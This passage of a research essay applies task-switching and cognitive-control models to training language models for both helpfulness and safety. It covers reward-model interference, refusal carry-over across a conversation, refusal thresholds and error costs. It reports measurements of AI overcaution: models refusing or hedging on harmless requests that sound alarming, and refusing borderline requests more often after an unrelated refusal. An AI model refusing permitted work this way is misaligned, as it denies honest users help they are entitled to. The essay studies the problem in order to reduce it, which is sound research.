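The same paper tested the model on people recruited online. They watched a cloud of red and blue dots and reported either the main colour or the direction of movement, using the same two keys for both tasks. The task changed at 25% of the transitions between short blocks for one group of 31 people, and at 75% for another group of 27.

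People who switched frequently had smaller switch costs in response time, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and there was no such difference in error rates. When Musslick, Bizyaeva and colleagues fitted the model to each person, the frequent switchers had lower gains, as predicted. Lower gain should also have made them easier to distract, but the two groups' costs on conflicting trials did not differ reliably. The experiment therefore supports the claim about flexibility better than the claim about stability. Both groups also had lower gains than would have maximised their accuracy, so something besides the trade-off seems to limit how hard people concentrate.

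Rewards can also shift the balance between flexibility and stability. In *Balancing Cognitive Flexibility and Stability* (Held, Goris and Braem, 2026), 412 people sorted words either by the size of the thing named or by whether it was living. People who had earned more for good answers after switching tasks later chose to switch more often, and they had difficulty unlearning this when the rewards reversed. People with an autism diagnosis or many autistic traits generally had less interference from the other task's rule and larger switch costs, as a trade-off predicts.

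Researchers still dispute whether the trade-off between stability and flexibility is unavoidable. Geddert, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling of control over task switching and cross-task interference*, fitted four models to two datasets from experiments that varied both how often the task changed and how much the tasks conflicted. The two models that placed stability and flexibility on a single scale could not reproduce the main patterns in the data, but the two with separate scales could. The most accurate model kept the scales separate but let them interact, which suggests that stability and flexibility trade off for some people and in some contexts.

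*Control dilemma*, by contrast, found that participants became more stable and less flexible when distractors were more common, and that a model with a single control system fitted them best. Janker, Musslick and Dreisbach, in *Control Dilemmas Exist on Different Levels of Information Processing*, suggest a way to reconcile such findings. Experiments may influence stability and flexibility at different levels of processing, and the trade-off may hold at the level of whole tasks.

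The dispute matters for context gates because, if the two properties always trade off, a gate that applies a mode firmly must be slow to leave it. If they can vary separately, a better design could apply a mode firmly and still leave it quickly. Musslick and Cohen mention one possibility, a mechanism that holds a task firmly but reduces its persistence as soon as a switch is needed.

### Control during learning

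These experiments concern performance after learning. In *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control*, Russin, Zolfaghar and colleagues (2022) asked how control affects the learning itself. Their network saw pairs of faces from a set of 16 and learned which person ranked higher in popularity or in competence. They trained it either on a blocked schedule, with one ranking after the other, or on an interleaved schedule, with the two kinds of trial in random order.

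A plain network quickly reached 100% accuracy on the interleaved schedule. On the blocked schedule, it forgot the first ranking while learning the second, because the new learning overwrote the old. Russin and colleagues added a control signal that activated half of the hidden units on popularity trials and the other half on competence trials. This prevented most of the forgetting, since each ranking had its own units.

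The next version let the control signal persist from one step to the next:

s(t) = clip(c(t) + clip(s(t − 1) − 1 + λ))

Here s is the signal that acts on the hidden units, and c is the part set by the current cue. c equals the control strength γ for units assigned to the current task and 0 for the rest. The clip function keeps values between 0 and 1, and λ sets the persistence. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, accuracy fell on the interleaved schedule but hardly changed on the blocked one. When Russin and colleagues lowered γ to 0.1, the drop in accuracy on interleaved trials disappeared, and blocked learning still worked.

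They interpret this as a trade-off between the strength of control and the cost of switching. But the equation explains much of the result. At λ = 0.9, an old signal loses 0.1 at each step, whatever its size. A signal of 1 is therefore at 0.9 on the first step after a switch and takes ten steps to reach zero, while a signal of 0.1 reaches zero in one. If signals instead lost a tenth of their current value at each step, weak and strong ones would fade at the same proportional rate. The weak signal also remained fully selective, because it silenced the units assigned to the other task. The experiment is therefore better evidence for clearing old signals quickly than for keeping control weak.

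The plain network handled interleaved trials without trouble, and it had no control signal that could fail. Developers who shuffle harmful and harmless prompts together train their models in a similar way, while those who add safety training as a separate final stage are closer to the blocked schedule, where giving each task its own units helped.

### Two explanations of switch costs

Psychologists disagree about what causes switch costs. According to the reconfiguration account, a person needs time to prepare for the new task, for example by retrieving its rules from memory. According to the inertia account, the old task is still partly active and interferes with the new one. The control models above rely mainly on inertia.

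The introduction to *Task Switching* (2023), an experimental study, notes that switch costs fall considerably when a valid cue appears well before the stimulus, as the reconfiguration account predicts. But some cost remains even after very long preparation intervals, according to *Cognitive flexibility and N2/P3 event-related brain potentials* (2020), so a lack of preparation time cannot fully explain switch costs.

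Brain recordings provide more direct evidence of inertia. Evans, Herron and Wilding (2015), in *Direct Real-Time Neural Evidence for Task-Set Inertia*, had people alternate every two trials between a memory task and a perceptual one. An electrical sign of memory retrieval also appeared on the first perceptual trial after each switch, though the task didn't require retrieval, and was much weaker on the second. People with more of this activity tended to have larger switch costs. Some researchers therefore combine the two accounts, as Zhu and Han (2022) report in *The Higher, More Complicated*.

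The accounts suggest different ways to fix a context gate. If the problem is reconfiguration, a clear cue before the request should help, such as the string an operator puts in the system prompt to select a mode. If the problem is inertia, the cue may not be enough while traces of the old mode remain, and removing them should help more.

### Four predictions for safety training

Models of cognitive control yield four predictions about language models. All four are analogies from findings on people and small networks, which work differently from language models.

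By analogy with tasks that share units, blending should hurt most where helpfulness and safety use the same representations but call for different responses. It should hurt algebra little, since no safety concern competes with the answer, and harmless questions about toxic chemicals more, because a model may use much of the same knowledge to explain a reaction and to recognise its dangers. A language model writes only one response, so the interference would probably appear as a hedged answer or an unnecessary refusal. The damage should also grow as refusal becomes a stronger habit, just as tasks D and E did more harm with more training. An equal drop in performance on algebra and on toxic chemicals would count against the analogy.

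This prediction also applies to output-based objectives, which usually train both aims in the same weights. Multiplying the scores or adding a veto changes which response earns the most reward but doesn't give each aim its own representations.

The stability-flexibility models imply that a strongly gated model should carry more of its old mode into the next request than a softly gated one. After refusing a dangerous request, it should be more likely to refuse a harmless one. After a long series of harmless questions, it should also be slower to detect a dangerous one. This effect should be largest on the first request after the type of request changes, and then fade. A fixed blend has no mode to carry over, although a model trained on it may still learn to change its behaviour with the context.

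Errors should also cluster at mode boundaries and on ambiguous cues. A boundary can fall between two requests, as in the task-switching experiments, or between two wordings of one request. Suppose a gate gives each prompt a score z, positive if the prompt seems harmless and negative if it seems harmful, and sets the helpfulness weight to 1/(1 + e^(−g·z)), where g is the gain. Two wordings of a dual-use prompt that score 0.5 and −0.5 get weights of 0.62 and 0.38 at a gain of 1, but 0.99 and 0.01 at a gain of 10. A strong gate would treat nearly identical requests in opposite ways, much as o3 did with the two versions of the fireworks question.

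In the attractor model, a network with no cue stays in its last mode if its gain is above 2 and drifts to an even mixture of the two modes if its gain is lower. Without a clear cue, a strong gate should therefore repeat its last mode, and a weak gate should produce a hedged response. An output-based objective doesn't choose a mode in advance, so its errors should depend more on how hard the response is to score than on how ambiguous the prompt is.

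Finally, practice on both aims should separate their representations, though Musslick and Cohen's simulations indicate that this depends on the kind of practice. Networks that practised each task alone developed shared representations for tasks with the same inputs. When training also included pairs of tasks performed together, those representations overlapped less and the delay on the second task shrank, disappearing at low and moderate levels of persistence.

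The closest equivalent in safety training is a prompt whose best response must be both useful and careful, such as a dual-use question that calls for a partial answer. Training on such prompts should separate the model's representations of the two aims more than alternating between openly harmful requests and ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues' merged prompts, which require a response to be both harmless and helpful, come close to this. Separation should take extra training, because developing new representations is slower than reusing old ones. A model trained on little safety data might therefore do better with shared representations, even if separate ones would eventually work better.

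### What a language model does not carry over

These models differ from a language model mainly in that they carry activity from one task into the next, as people do. The model of human control in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024), for example, has a context module that combines its previous state with the current stimulus and memories of similar situations. A language model carries no activity between separate conversations, and its weights change only in training. If two users send the same prompt in new conversations, the model starts from the same state for both, whatever it was doing just before.

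In the 2018 model, the old task persists because each unit's input includes the previous trial's activity. Setting the weights w_ii and w_ij to 0 and removing the averaging with earlier inputs makes each unit respond only to the current cue, so raising the gain causes no carry-over. A gate that sees a single prompt in a new conversation also has no earlier activity to carry over, so the prediction that stronger gates carry over more of the old mode does not apply to it.

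Carry-over can still happen within a conversation, but only through the text. When a user asks a harmless question after a dangerous one, the model processes the new question together with the earlier request and its own refusal. A router that reads the model's internal state may respond to all three. An application that saves notes about a user and adds them to later conversations could also carry a mode into those conversations, again through text.

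In the control networks, activity from the old task fades over a few trials, but an earlier refusal stays in a model's context word for word until something removes it. Its influence could therefore last much longer than a human switch cost. It could also be negligible, because training can teach a model to disregard earlier text that is irrelevant to the current request. Any switch cost would mostly be errors rather than slower responses, since a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether or not the task has just changed.

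A developer can tell these possibilities apart by sending the same request at the start of a new conversation, after a request of the same kind, and after a request that calls for the other mode. If the response changes only in the last case, the old mode has probably carried over. If the response is equally poor in all three cases, the more likely causes are interference in the weights or a gate that misclassifies the request.

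## Which costs more, interference or switching?

The control models suggest that interference is mainly a problem for a blend, while switch costs are mainly a problem for a gate. Researchers have looked for both effects in language models, but most studies of switching use tasks unrelated to safety.

### One reward model or two

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models to look for interference. They started from six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. From each one they trained a helpfulness specialist, a harmlessness specialist and a mixed model, using three random seeds for each type. The data were about 161,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues had released. The mixed models learned from all of them and each specialist only from its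 own part, so lack of data can't explain why a mixed model does worse than a specialist.

The tests came from three public benchmarks, 17 of them for helpfulness and eight for harmlessness. On each question, the reward model has to give the best response the highest score. Tanwar and Atanasova then calculated behavioural retention, which is the share of questions that at least one specialist got right and the mixed model also got right:

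retention = |C_mixed ∩ (C_help ∪ C_harm)| / |C_help ∪ C_harm|

Each C is the set of questions that a model answered correctly. A retention of 1 means that the mixed model could still do everything the specialists could. Retention averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tests and 0.623 on harmlessness tests. It reached 0.96 on a test of ordinary instruction following and 0.87 on refusing offensive requests, but was 0.43 on refusing dangerous requests and only about 0.24 on some adversarial tests, where the worse response looks better. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training keeps coarse behaviour, such as simple refusals, but loses finer judgement.

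These averages probably overstate the damage, because retention compares the mixed model with a perfect gate that always picks whichever specialist is right. If two specialists disagreed on every two-choice question, one of them would always be right, so the gate would score 100% and retention would equal the mixed model's accuracy. Something like this happened on the adversarial tests. On one, the harmlessness specialists scored 74%, the helpfulness specialists 23% and the mixed models 21%. But the harmlessness specialists also scored only 18% on an easy test of instruction following. They may have learned to prefer the less impressive response, which is usually wrong on easy questions and right on trick questions. If so, a mixed model that lacks this preference hasn't lost a skill.

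Plain accuracy is easier to interpret. The table gives averages over all the starting models.

| Test | Harmlessness specialist | Helpfulness specialist | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.8% | 40.1% |
| Harmless requests with alarming words (should answer) | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Similar but harmful requests (should refuse) | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Dangerous requests (should refuse) | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |

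Joint training did no harm in mathematics, but it lowered scores by 27 points on harmless requests that sound alarming. The control models predict this pattern.

The specialists, however, hardly distinguish between requests. One nearly always prefers a refusal, and the other nearly always prefers an answer. Averaged over the two middle rows, each specialist scores about 52% or less, and the mixed model scores 75%. A perfect gate between the specialists would score 95%, 20 points more than the mixed model, and a gate that always chose wrongly would score about 9%. If a gate's errors are unrelated to the specialists' errors, it must choose correctly at least 77% of the time to beat the mixed model.

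The mixed models also scored responses closer together, even when they ranked them correctly. During reinforcement learning, a smaller gap between scores acts like a larger KL penalty, so the policy would learn both aims more weakly. A developer can correct this by rescaling the rewards if all the gaps have shrunk by about the same factor.

### Neurons that both aims use

Lower accuracy could also mean that a small model is bad at telling requests apart, so Tanwar and Atanasova looked for interference inside the models. They counted a neuron as important for an aim if its average activation on that aim's data was in the top 10%. When they set the important neurons in the harmlessness specialists to zero, accuracy fell by 12 points on harmlessness tests and rose slightly on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness specialists, the same procedure lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7 points and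 raised it on harmlessness by about 5. The neurons important for one aim thus tend to reduce accuracy on the other. In GPT-2 large, however, zeroing the important neurons made little difference.

The two specialists also relied on many of the same neurons. About 50% of the neurons important to either were important to both, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. Setting these shared neurons to zero in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Removing either group of neurons important to only one specialist lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. The shared group was up to twice as large as either of the others, which explains some, but not most, of this difference.

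The two aims could share a neuron because both need the same information, which would not be a problem. To check, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a test as 1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and 0.38 for randomly chosen ones. On helpfulness tests, it was close to zero for both groups.

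The shared neurons pull the mixed model in opposite directions, but only on the tests where refusing is sometimes right. This is the most direct evidence that the two aims interfere with each other, though it comes from eight tests and from reward models. A policy trained on those models' scores would inherit their errors. The two aims could also interfere within a chat model's own weights, even with two separate reward models, and this experiment can't detect that.

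### Whether interference shrinks with size

In the same experiment, the specialists' advantage over the mixed model shrank as the SmolLM2 models grew. On held-out comparisons, the specialists averaged about 6 points more at 135 million parameters, 4 points more at 360 million and 1 point more at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend, with gaps of about 5, 3.5 and 6 points from the smallest to the largest. But the largest GPT-2 specialists were barely more accurate than the smallest, so the extra parameters had added little capability. Interference may therefore depend on how capable the model is, with size mattering only as far as it adds capability.

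Results from larger models support the same conclusion. In their 2022 mixture experiment, Bai and colleagues found that extra weight on harmlessness reduced helpfulness far less at 52 billion parameters than at 13 million. Wen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter reward model improved on both aims when trained on them together. Overall accuracy can still hide a problem on dual-use prompts, because they make up a small part of most test sets. There seems to be no comparable study of shared neurons in a model as large as those companies now deploy.

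### Changing task in the middle of a conversation

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, made the first systematic attempt to measure switch costs in chat models. They asked each model the same questions in an empty conversation and after six correctly answered examples of a different task. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy, relative to the empty conversation, on abstract algebra questions.

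| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (no switch) | +16.2 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +32.9 |
| Summarising news | −10.4 | −7.6 | −19.3 | −22.6 |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1 | −7.6 | −12.3 | −8.5 |
| Judging film reviews | +1.8 | −9.2 | −13.1 | +12.2 |

Most switches lowered accuracy, but some of the estimates are very uncertain. For example, GPT-3.5's fall of 10.4% after summarising has a margin of 11.3 either way. The effect also depended on the final task. When the models had to judge whether a film review was positive, switching changed accuracy by between −5.3% and +2.7%. Gupta and colleagues found that the length of the earlier answers didn't predict the losses, and that the difference between the two tasks predicted them only weakly.

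Psychologists would use repetition of the same task as the baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the sign of the result. Mistral did 12% better at algebra after judging film reviews than in an empty conversation, but about 16% worse than after other algebra questions. After summarising, it did 23% worse than in an empty conversation and 42% worse than after other algebra questions. For a language model, repeated trials are also worked examples, so a comparison with repetition counts the loss of those examples as part of the switch cost.

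This complicates the main replication on newer models, *Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026), which used repetition as its baseline. The paper tested GPT-4.1-mini, Gemma-3n, Qwen3-VL and Pixtral on six tasks, half of them involving images. Performance on an image task was 19% to 43% lower after five examples of a text task than after five examples of the image task itself. When the switch was from images to text, performance was only 1% to 8% lower. Changing the kind of reasoning required made no significant difference. Changing the form of the answer, such as from choosing a label to writing a sentence, lowered GPT-4.1-mini's performance after longer histories but had little consistent effect on the other models.

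Inertia can't easily explain why the performance drop is so lopsided. Missing examples of the new task might, because two of the image tasks expect very short answers and the third compares captions with reference texts, so a model that hasn't seen the expected style could lose many points for good answers. The drop also grew with the number of examples. When GPT-4.1-mini switched from text to images, its performance fell 19% after one example and 35% after five. Both explanations fit this, since a longer history means more of the old task and more missing examples of the new one.

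Long conversations can also lower performance without any change of task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports average drops of 30% to 40%, in strong and weak models alike, when users reveal a problem bit by bit instead of stating it all at once. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, performance was about 95% of normal. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the drop by replaying 2,973 such conversations with those replies replaced by neutral text. Performance rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, with larger effects for some tasks and models. Old replies are therefore a small part of the problem on average, which is weak support for a general switch cost in language models.

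### Distraction and rule changes

Many of the psychological test batteries often cited as evidence about switching measure distraction within a single task. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes irrelevant material inside one prompt from a change of task during a conversation. The distinction matters for safety training because an alarming word in a harmless request is a distraction, and it can mislead a model in the first message of a conversation, when no earlier mode exists to carry over.

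In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 such tests. In the Stroop test, a colour label replaced the coloured print. The models' accuracy was 92.6% when the word and the colour agreed and 55.5% when they conflicted, while people in an earlier study scored 97.6% and 92.5%. On conflicting trials, the models answered with the written word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

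Conflict raised the error rate much less in larger models, by about 9 percentage points among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, compared with 37 for the whole group and 5 for people. With only nine models this figure is imprecise, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and Stroop interference across all 54. The human participants also had a time limit, unlike the models, so human and model errors aren't strictly comparable.

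The flanker test, in which participants respond to a central symbol and ignore its neighbours, gave a less clear result. Conflicting neighbours raised the models' errors by 12.5 points and people's by 5.9, but the difference between the two increases wasn't reliable. Many models did so badly on the easy trials that conflict could hardly make them worse. Among the 18 models that beat chance on easy trials, conflict raised errors by 32 points more than it did in people.

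de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, used a harder version, in which each letter stands for one of two keys. Six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters were almost perfect without conflict and scored about 40% to 60% with it, where guessing would give 50%. As de Langis and colleagues point out, the models may have had trouble finding the centre of a string of letters instead of ignoring the rest.

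Card sorting comes closer to real switching. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and learn after each card whether they were right. The rule changes from time to time without warning. Psychologists call the mistakes participants make by continuing to use the old rule perseverative errors.

The six models De Langis and colleagues tested sorted only 27% to 44% of cards correctly, well below the 70% to 80% typical of people, and the largest models did no better than the smaller ones. Between 31% and 50% of their answers followed the previous rule, but a model choosing among the three rules at random would do so about a third of the time, so this isn't clear evidence of inertia. The models also didn't improve as they got more feedback on the same rule. They mostly failed to find the rule before it changed, so they often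 had no rule to carry over.

Those models had to answer immediately, which made a large difference. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, ran the test on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changing the rule after every run of ten correct answers. When the models answered directly from text, they completed an average of 0.3 to 0.5 runs in 64 cards. When they reasoned step by step, they completed 4.6 to 5.0, compared with an average of 4.73 for 30 people, and their perseverative errors fell to about the human level. A version about alien planets gave similar results, so the models hadn't simply memorised a well-known test.

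Newer models have kept this ability. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and found that more of them scored in the human range on card sorting than on abstract reasoning or spatial memory. Weaker models still struggled when the cards were images. After finding the right rule, they often stopped following it or went back to one that the feedback had already ruled out.

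A capable model that can reason before answering therefore has little trouble dropping an old rule. Writing out the current rule may help by adding a cue to the context, next to the traces of the old one. The same might hold for a model that reasons about whether a request is harmful. But card sorting doesn't separate how much switching hurts performance from how hard it is to notice that a switch is needed. None of these batteries compares switch trials with repeat trials when the model knows which task comes next.

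### Requests that follow a refusal

For safety training, the most relevant question is whether refusing one request makes a model more likely to then refuse a harmless one on another subject. The closest thing to a test is a control condition in a persuasion experiment. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) asked nine commercial models 60 questions that called for a negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about known problems. Sometimes the question opened the conversation. In the control condition, it came after the model had received, and usually refused, an exaggerated demand about something else.

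The earlier refusal lowered five models' answer rates by 12 to 31 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate, for example, fell from 26% to almost zero. But the rate rose by 17 points for Claude Opus 5 and by 11 for Opus 4.5, and it didn't change reliably for the other two models.

The drops are hard to attribute to the refusals, because a harmless question had much the same effect. When the conversation began with a neutral question about the same kind of institution, all nine models became less likely to give the opinion, by about 18 points on average. GPT-5 mini answered 33% of the time after a refusal and 12% after a harmless exchange. A factual exchange may set a tone in which a blunt opinion seems out of place.

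Jordan also used prompts from public safety tests, choosing ones that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The table shows the change in the answer rate, in percentage points, compared with an empty conversation. The values are calculated from the differences Jordan reports, and the table includes only models with at least 30 prompts.

| Model | Prompts | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal |
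|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 0 | −17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 144 | 0 | −6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | +5 | −11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 105 | +4 | −17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | −3 | −28 |

This looks much more like carry-over, because every model answered less often after a refusal, while a harmless exchange made little difference. A refusal had the opposite effect on Opus 5 in the opinion questions, so what the user asks for seems to matter as much as the model.

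The result is limited because Jordan collected only one reply per prompt in each condition. The prompts were also borderline by design, so any influence would show up more strongly than on an ordinary question about cooking or code, and some were controversial enough that refusing may have been reasonable. The harmless question was on the same topic as the final request, while the refused one was on a different topic, so the change of subject could explain part of the drop. Jordan notes that the experiment lacked a condition with a harmless question on an unrelated subject. No published experiment seems to have included one, so refusal carry-over has not yet been measured separately from the effect of changing the subject.

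There is less evidence about the opposite error, in which harmless conversation makes a model less likely to detect a harmful request. *ALTSTEER* includes a small test of a gate that reads a model's internal state to detect requests the model should refuse. The gate responded to 93.0% of harmful requests on their own and to 89.5% when a harmless exchange on a related topic came first. A single exchange is a weak test, and a long, friendly conversation might have a larger effect.

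Carry-over would also matter less if users could easily undo it. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 398 requests that sounded harmful but had an innocent purpose. The models' first replies contained between 11% and 38% of the information that the user legitimately needed. This rose to between 25% and 72% when the request stated its purpose from the start. When the user explained the purpose only after the first reply, the models eventually supplied between 37% and 75% over a longer conversation, and 13 of the 14 did better than when the purpose was stated from the start.

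Part of that recovery comes from having several replies in which to cover the material. But conversations of the same kind in which the user only complained, rephrased the request or made small talk ended at between 15% and 50%, so the explanation itself made a large difference. A clear cue can therefore move a model out of its safety mode even while its cautious first reply is still in the context, as the reconfiguration account of switch costs would suggest. Zheng and colleagues tested only further discussion of the same request, so their results don't show whether caution spreads to a new one.

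### Which cost has the better evidence

The evidence that interference hurts performance is stronger than the evidence that switching does, but it comes mostly from small models. Tanwar and Atanasova changed only the training objective and the data that went with it, repeated the training with several seeds, and found neurons that pull in opposite directions. The drop in performance is clear in reward models with a few hundred million parameters. At 1.7 billion parameters, it shrinks to about one point on ordinary comparisons in the better of their two model families, and results from models with 7 billion parameters or more suggest that learning the aims together can even help. A developer with a large model therefore has little reason to separate the two aims just to avoid interference, except perhaps on dual-use prompts, where nobody has measured interference well.

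The evidence for switch costs is weaker but comes from models that people use today. Refusals seem to carry over to borderline requests, by roughly 6 to 28 points in Jordan's data. But the prediction was that refusals would carry over more in a strongly gated model than in a softly gated or blended one, and none of these experiments varied the gate. Comparing models from different companies can't settle the question either, because they differ in too many other ways. A fair test would be to train the same large model twice, once with a fixed blend and once with a hard gate, then compare how much a refusal changes each version's answers to the same harmless requests.

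## How often the wrong mode is selected, and what it costs

A gate can select the wrong mode even on the first message of a conversation, when there is no earlier mode to carry over. It can put a harmful request in the helpfulness mode (a miss) or a harmless request in the safety mode (a false alarm). Smoke detectors and medical screening tests make the same two errors, and the standard mathematics for these errors shows how cautious a gate should be.

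### Where to set the threshold

The earlier comparison of an answer's benefit to honest users with the harm from misuse also gives a threshold for the gate. Suppose a request is harmful with probability p, a miss costs c_m, a false alarm costs c_f and a correct choice costs nothing. The safety mode is cheaper when p·c_m is greater than (1 − p)·c_f, which rearranges to

p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. At that threshold, 20 of every 21 senders mean no harm, so even a perfectly calibrated gate will turn away many honest people. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and if a miss is 1,000 times as bad, it is about 0.001.

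The probability depends on how common harmful requests are as well as on the wording. Let q be the share of all requests that are harmful, and let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a harmful sender than a harmless one would write this particular prompt. By Bayes' rule, the gate should choose the safety mode when

L > (c_f / c_m) · (1 − q)/q

At the same 20-to-1 cost ratio, L must exceed 0.05 if half of all requests are harmful, 0.95 if 5% are, and about 50 if 0.1% are.

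Training sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, as Zhou and colleagues' did. A gate that learned its probabilities from such a set would refuse far too often on traffic that is only 5% harmful. It would refuse some prompts that a harmless sender is almost 20 times as likely to write as a harmful sender. The developer could correct this without retraining by raising the gate's threshold for refusal from an estimated 0.048 probability of harm to about 0.49.

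### Llama 2's threshold as a detector

Llama 2's reward rule included a detector of this kind, which flagged responses to untagged prompts if their safety score was below 0.15. Touvron and colleagues report that, on their safety test set, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe (precision), and it caught 55% of all unsafe responses (recall).

For every 100 unsafe responses, the threshold caught 55 and missed 45. It also flagged about 7 safe responses, since 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. On untagged prompts, the reward for the 45 missed responses would depend on helpfulness alone.

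The false-alarm rate depends on how many safe responses the test set contained. In the full safety data, both responses were unsafe in 35% of comparisons and one was unsafe in another 18%, so 44% of all responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, 100 unsafe responses came with about 127 safe ones, and 7 false alarms are a rate of about 5%.

Precision would be much lower where unsafe responses are rare. If only 1% were unsafe, 10,000 responses would include 100 unsafe ones and 9,900 safe ones. The same detector would still catch 55 of the unsafe responses, but it would also flag about 500 safe ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct.

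The threshold of 0.15 also looks lenient. If the safety score were exactly the probability that a response is safe, the rule would flag a response only when it was more than 85% likely to be unsafe. That threshold is best if a false alarm is nearly six times as bad as a miss. The leniency is easier to defend in training than in a deployed filter, because no user receives the response and the tagged prompts already get a safety reward. But the policy still learns from every harmful answer that goes unflagged and gets a high score.

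### A faulty gate against a cautious blend

In the earlier example, a fixed blend with a helpfulness weight of 0.30 refused the harmful prompt A but hedged on the harmless prompt B. Suppose all traffic consists of prompts like these two. The blend never misses, but it treats every harmless request as a false alarm. Compare it with a gate that has a 5% false-alarm rate and misses a share m of harmful requests. If one false alarm costs 1 and one miss costs 20, the average costs per request are

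blend: 1 − q

gate: 20·q·m + 0.05·(1 − q)

The gate is worse when m exceeds 0.95·(1 − q)/(20·q).

| Share of requests that are harmful | Miss rate above which the gate is worse |
|---|---|
| 1% | No such rate |
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 5% |

A gate with Llama 2's error rates, which misses 45% of harmful requests, would do better than the blend as long as fewer than about 10% of requests were harmful. The relative severity of the two errors matters as much as the share of harmful requests. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and 5% of requests were harmful, the gate would do worse than the blend once it missed more than about 2% of harmful requests.

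This blend is easy to beat, since few developers would release a model that hedges on every harmless request that sounds alarming. If better safety scores cut its hedging to 20% of harmless requests, the break-even miss rate at a 5% harmful share would fall from 90% to 14%, so a gate would have to be fairly accurate to be worth using.

Which scheme is better depends on who is asking, and companies publish little about that. One exception is Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on the Claude app were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% involved requests that broke the company's election policies. If all the violations came from election conversations, roughly one such conversation in 255 was harmful. On this traffic, a gate with 5% false alarms and 10% misses would do worse than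 the fully cautious blend only if a miss were more than about 2,400 times as bad as a false alarm. The estimate is rough, because 0.002% of the sample is only about five conversations, and any violations the analysis did not detect would raise the rate.

Safety tests use a very different mix. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), half of the 600 test prompts were harmful. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all of them appropriately, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made one error (99.8%). Even with zero errors on 300 legitimate prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. If one request in 255 is harmful, a 1% rate would produce between two and three wrongful refusals for every harmful request. The models did less well in simulated influence campaigns that unfolded over several turns, where Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%.

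### Two wordings of one request

A threshold can put nearly identical requests in opposite modes. For example, o3 answered one version of the fireworks question and refused the other. In the written reasoning that Yuan and colleagues published, o3 treated the first version as a design calculation. The second version opened with a direct question about how to light the charge, and o3 connected it with rules against helping people use weapons.

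A request's wording can be evidence of the sender's intent, so treating two wordings differently isn't always a mistake. Suppose the first wording has a 4% chance of coming from someone who means harm and the second a 6% chance. If answering a harmful sender is a loss of 20 and refusing a harmless one is a loss of 1, the expected loss for the first wording is 0.80 for answering and 0.96 for refusing. For the second, it is 1.20 for answering and 0.94 for refusing. A gate with accurate probabilities would answer the first and refuse the second, but reversing either decision would add little to the expected loss.

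The larger problem is that both options have a high expected loss near the threshold, where the loss from the better one peaks at about 0.95. A partial answer might carry a loss of 0.4 when the user is honest and 2 when the user is harmful, since it gives the harmful user a tenth of the help. Its expected loss at the threshold would be about 0.48, half that of either extreme, and it would be the best choice for any probability of harm between about 2% and 23%. This reduction in expected loss is the argument for safe completions. Given the first wording, GPT-5 withheld the specifications but pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without values.

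Such errors are difficult to measure because someone has to decide which mode was right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that intent is fairly subjective and that their automatic grader tended to be conservative, labelling some prompts malicious that were arguably dual-use.

### Error rates in recent models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 models whose weights are public. Other language models classified each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table gives their results for five models on OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The last two columns give the total cost per 100 requests at the 20-to-1 cost ratio, counting one false alarm as 1.

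| Model | Over-refusal | Missed harm | Cost if 0.5% are harmful | Cost if 5% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
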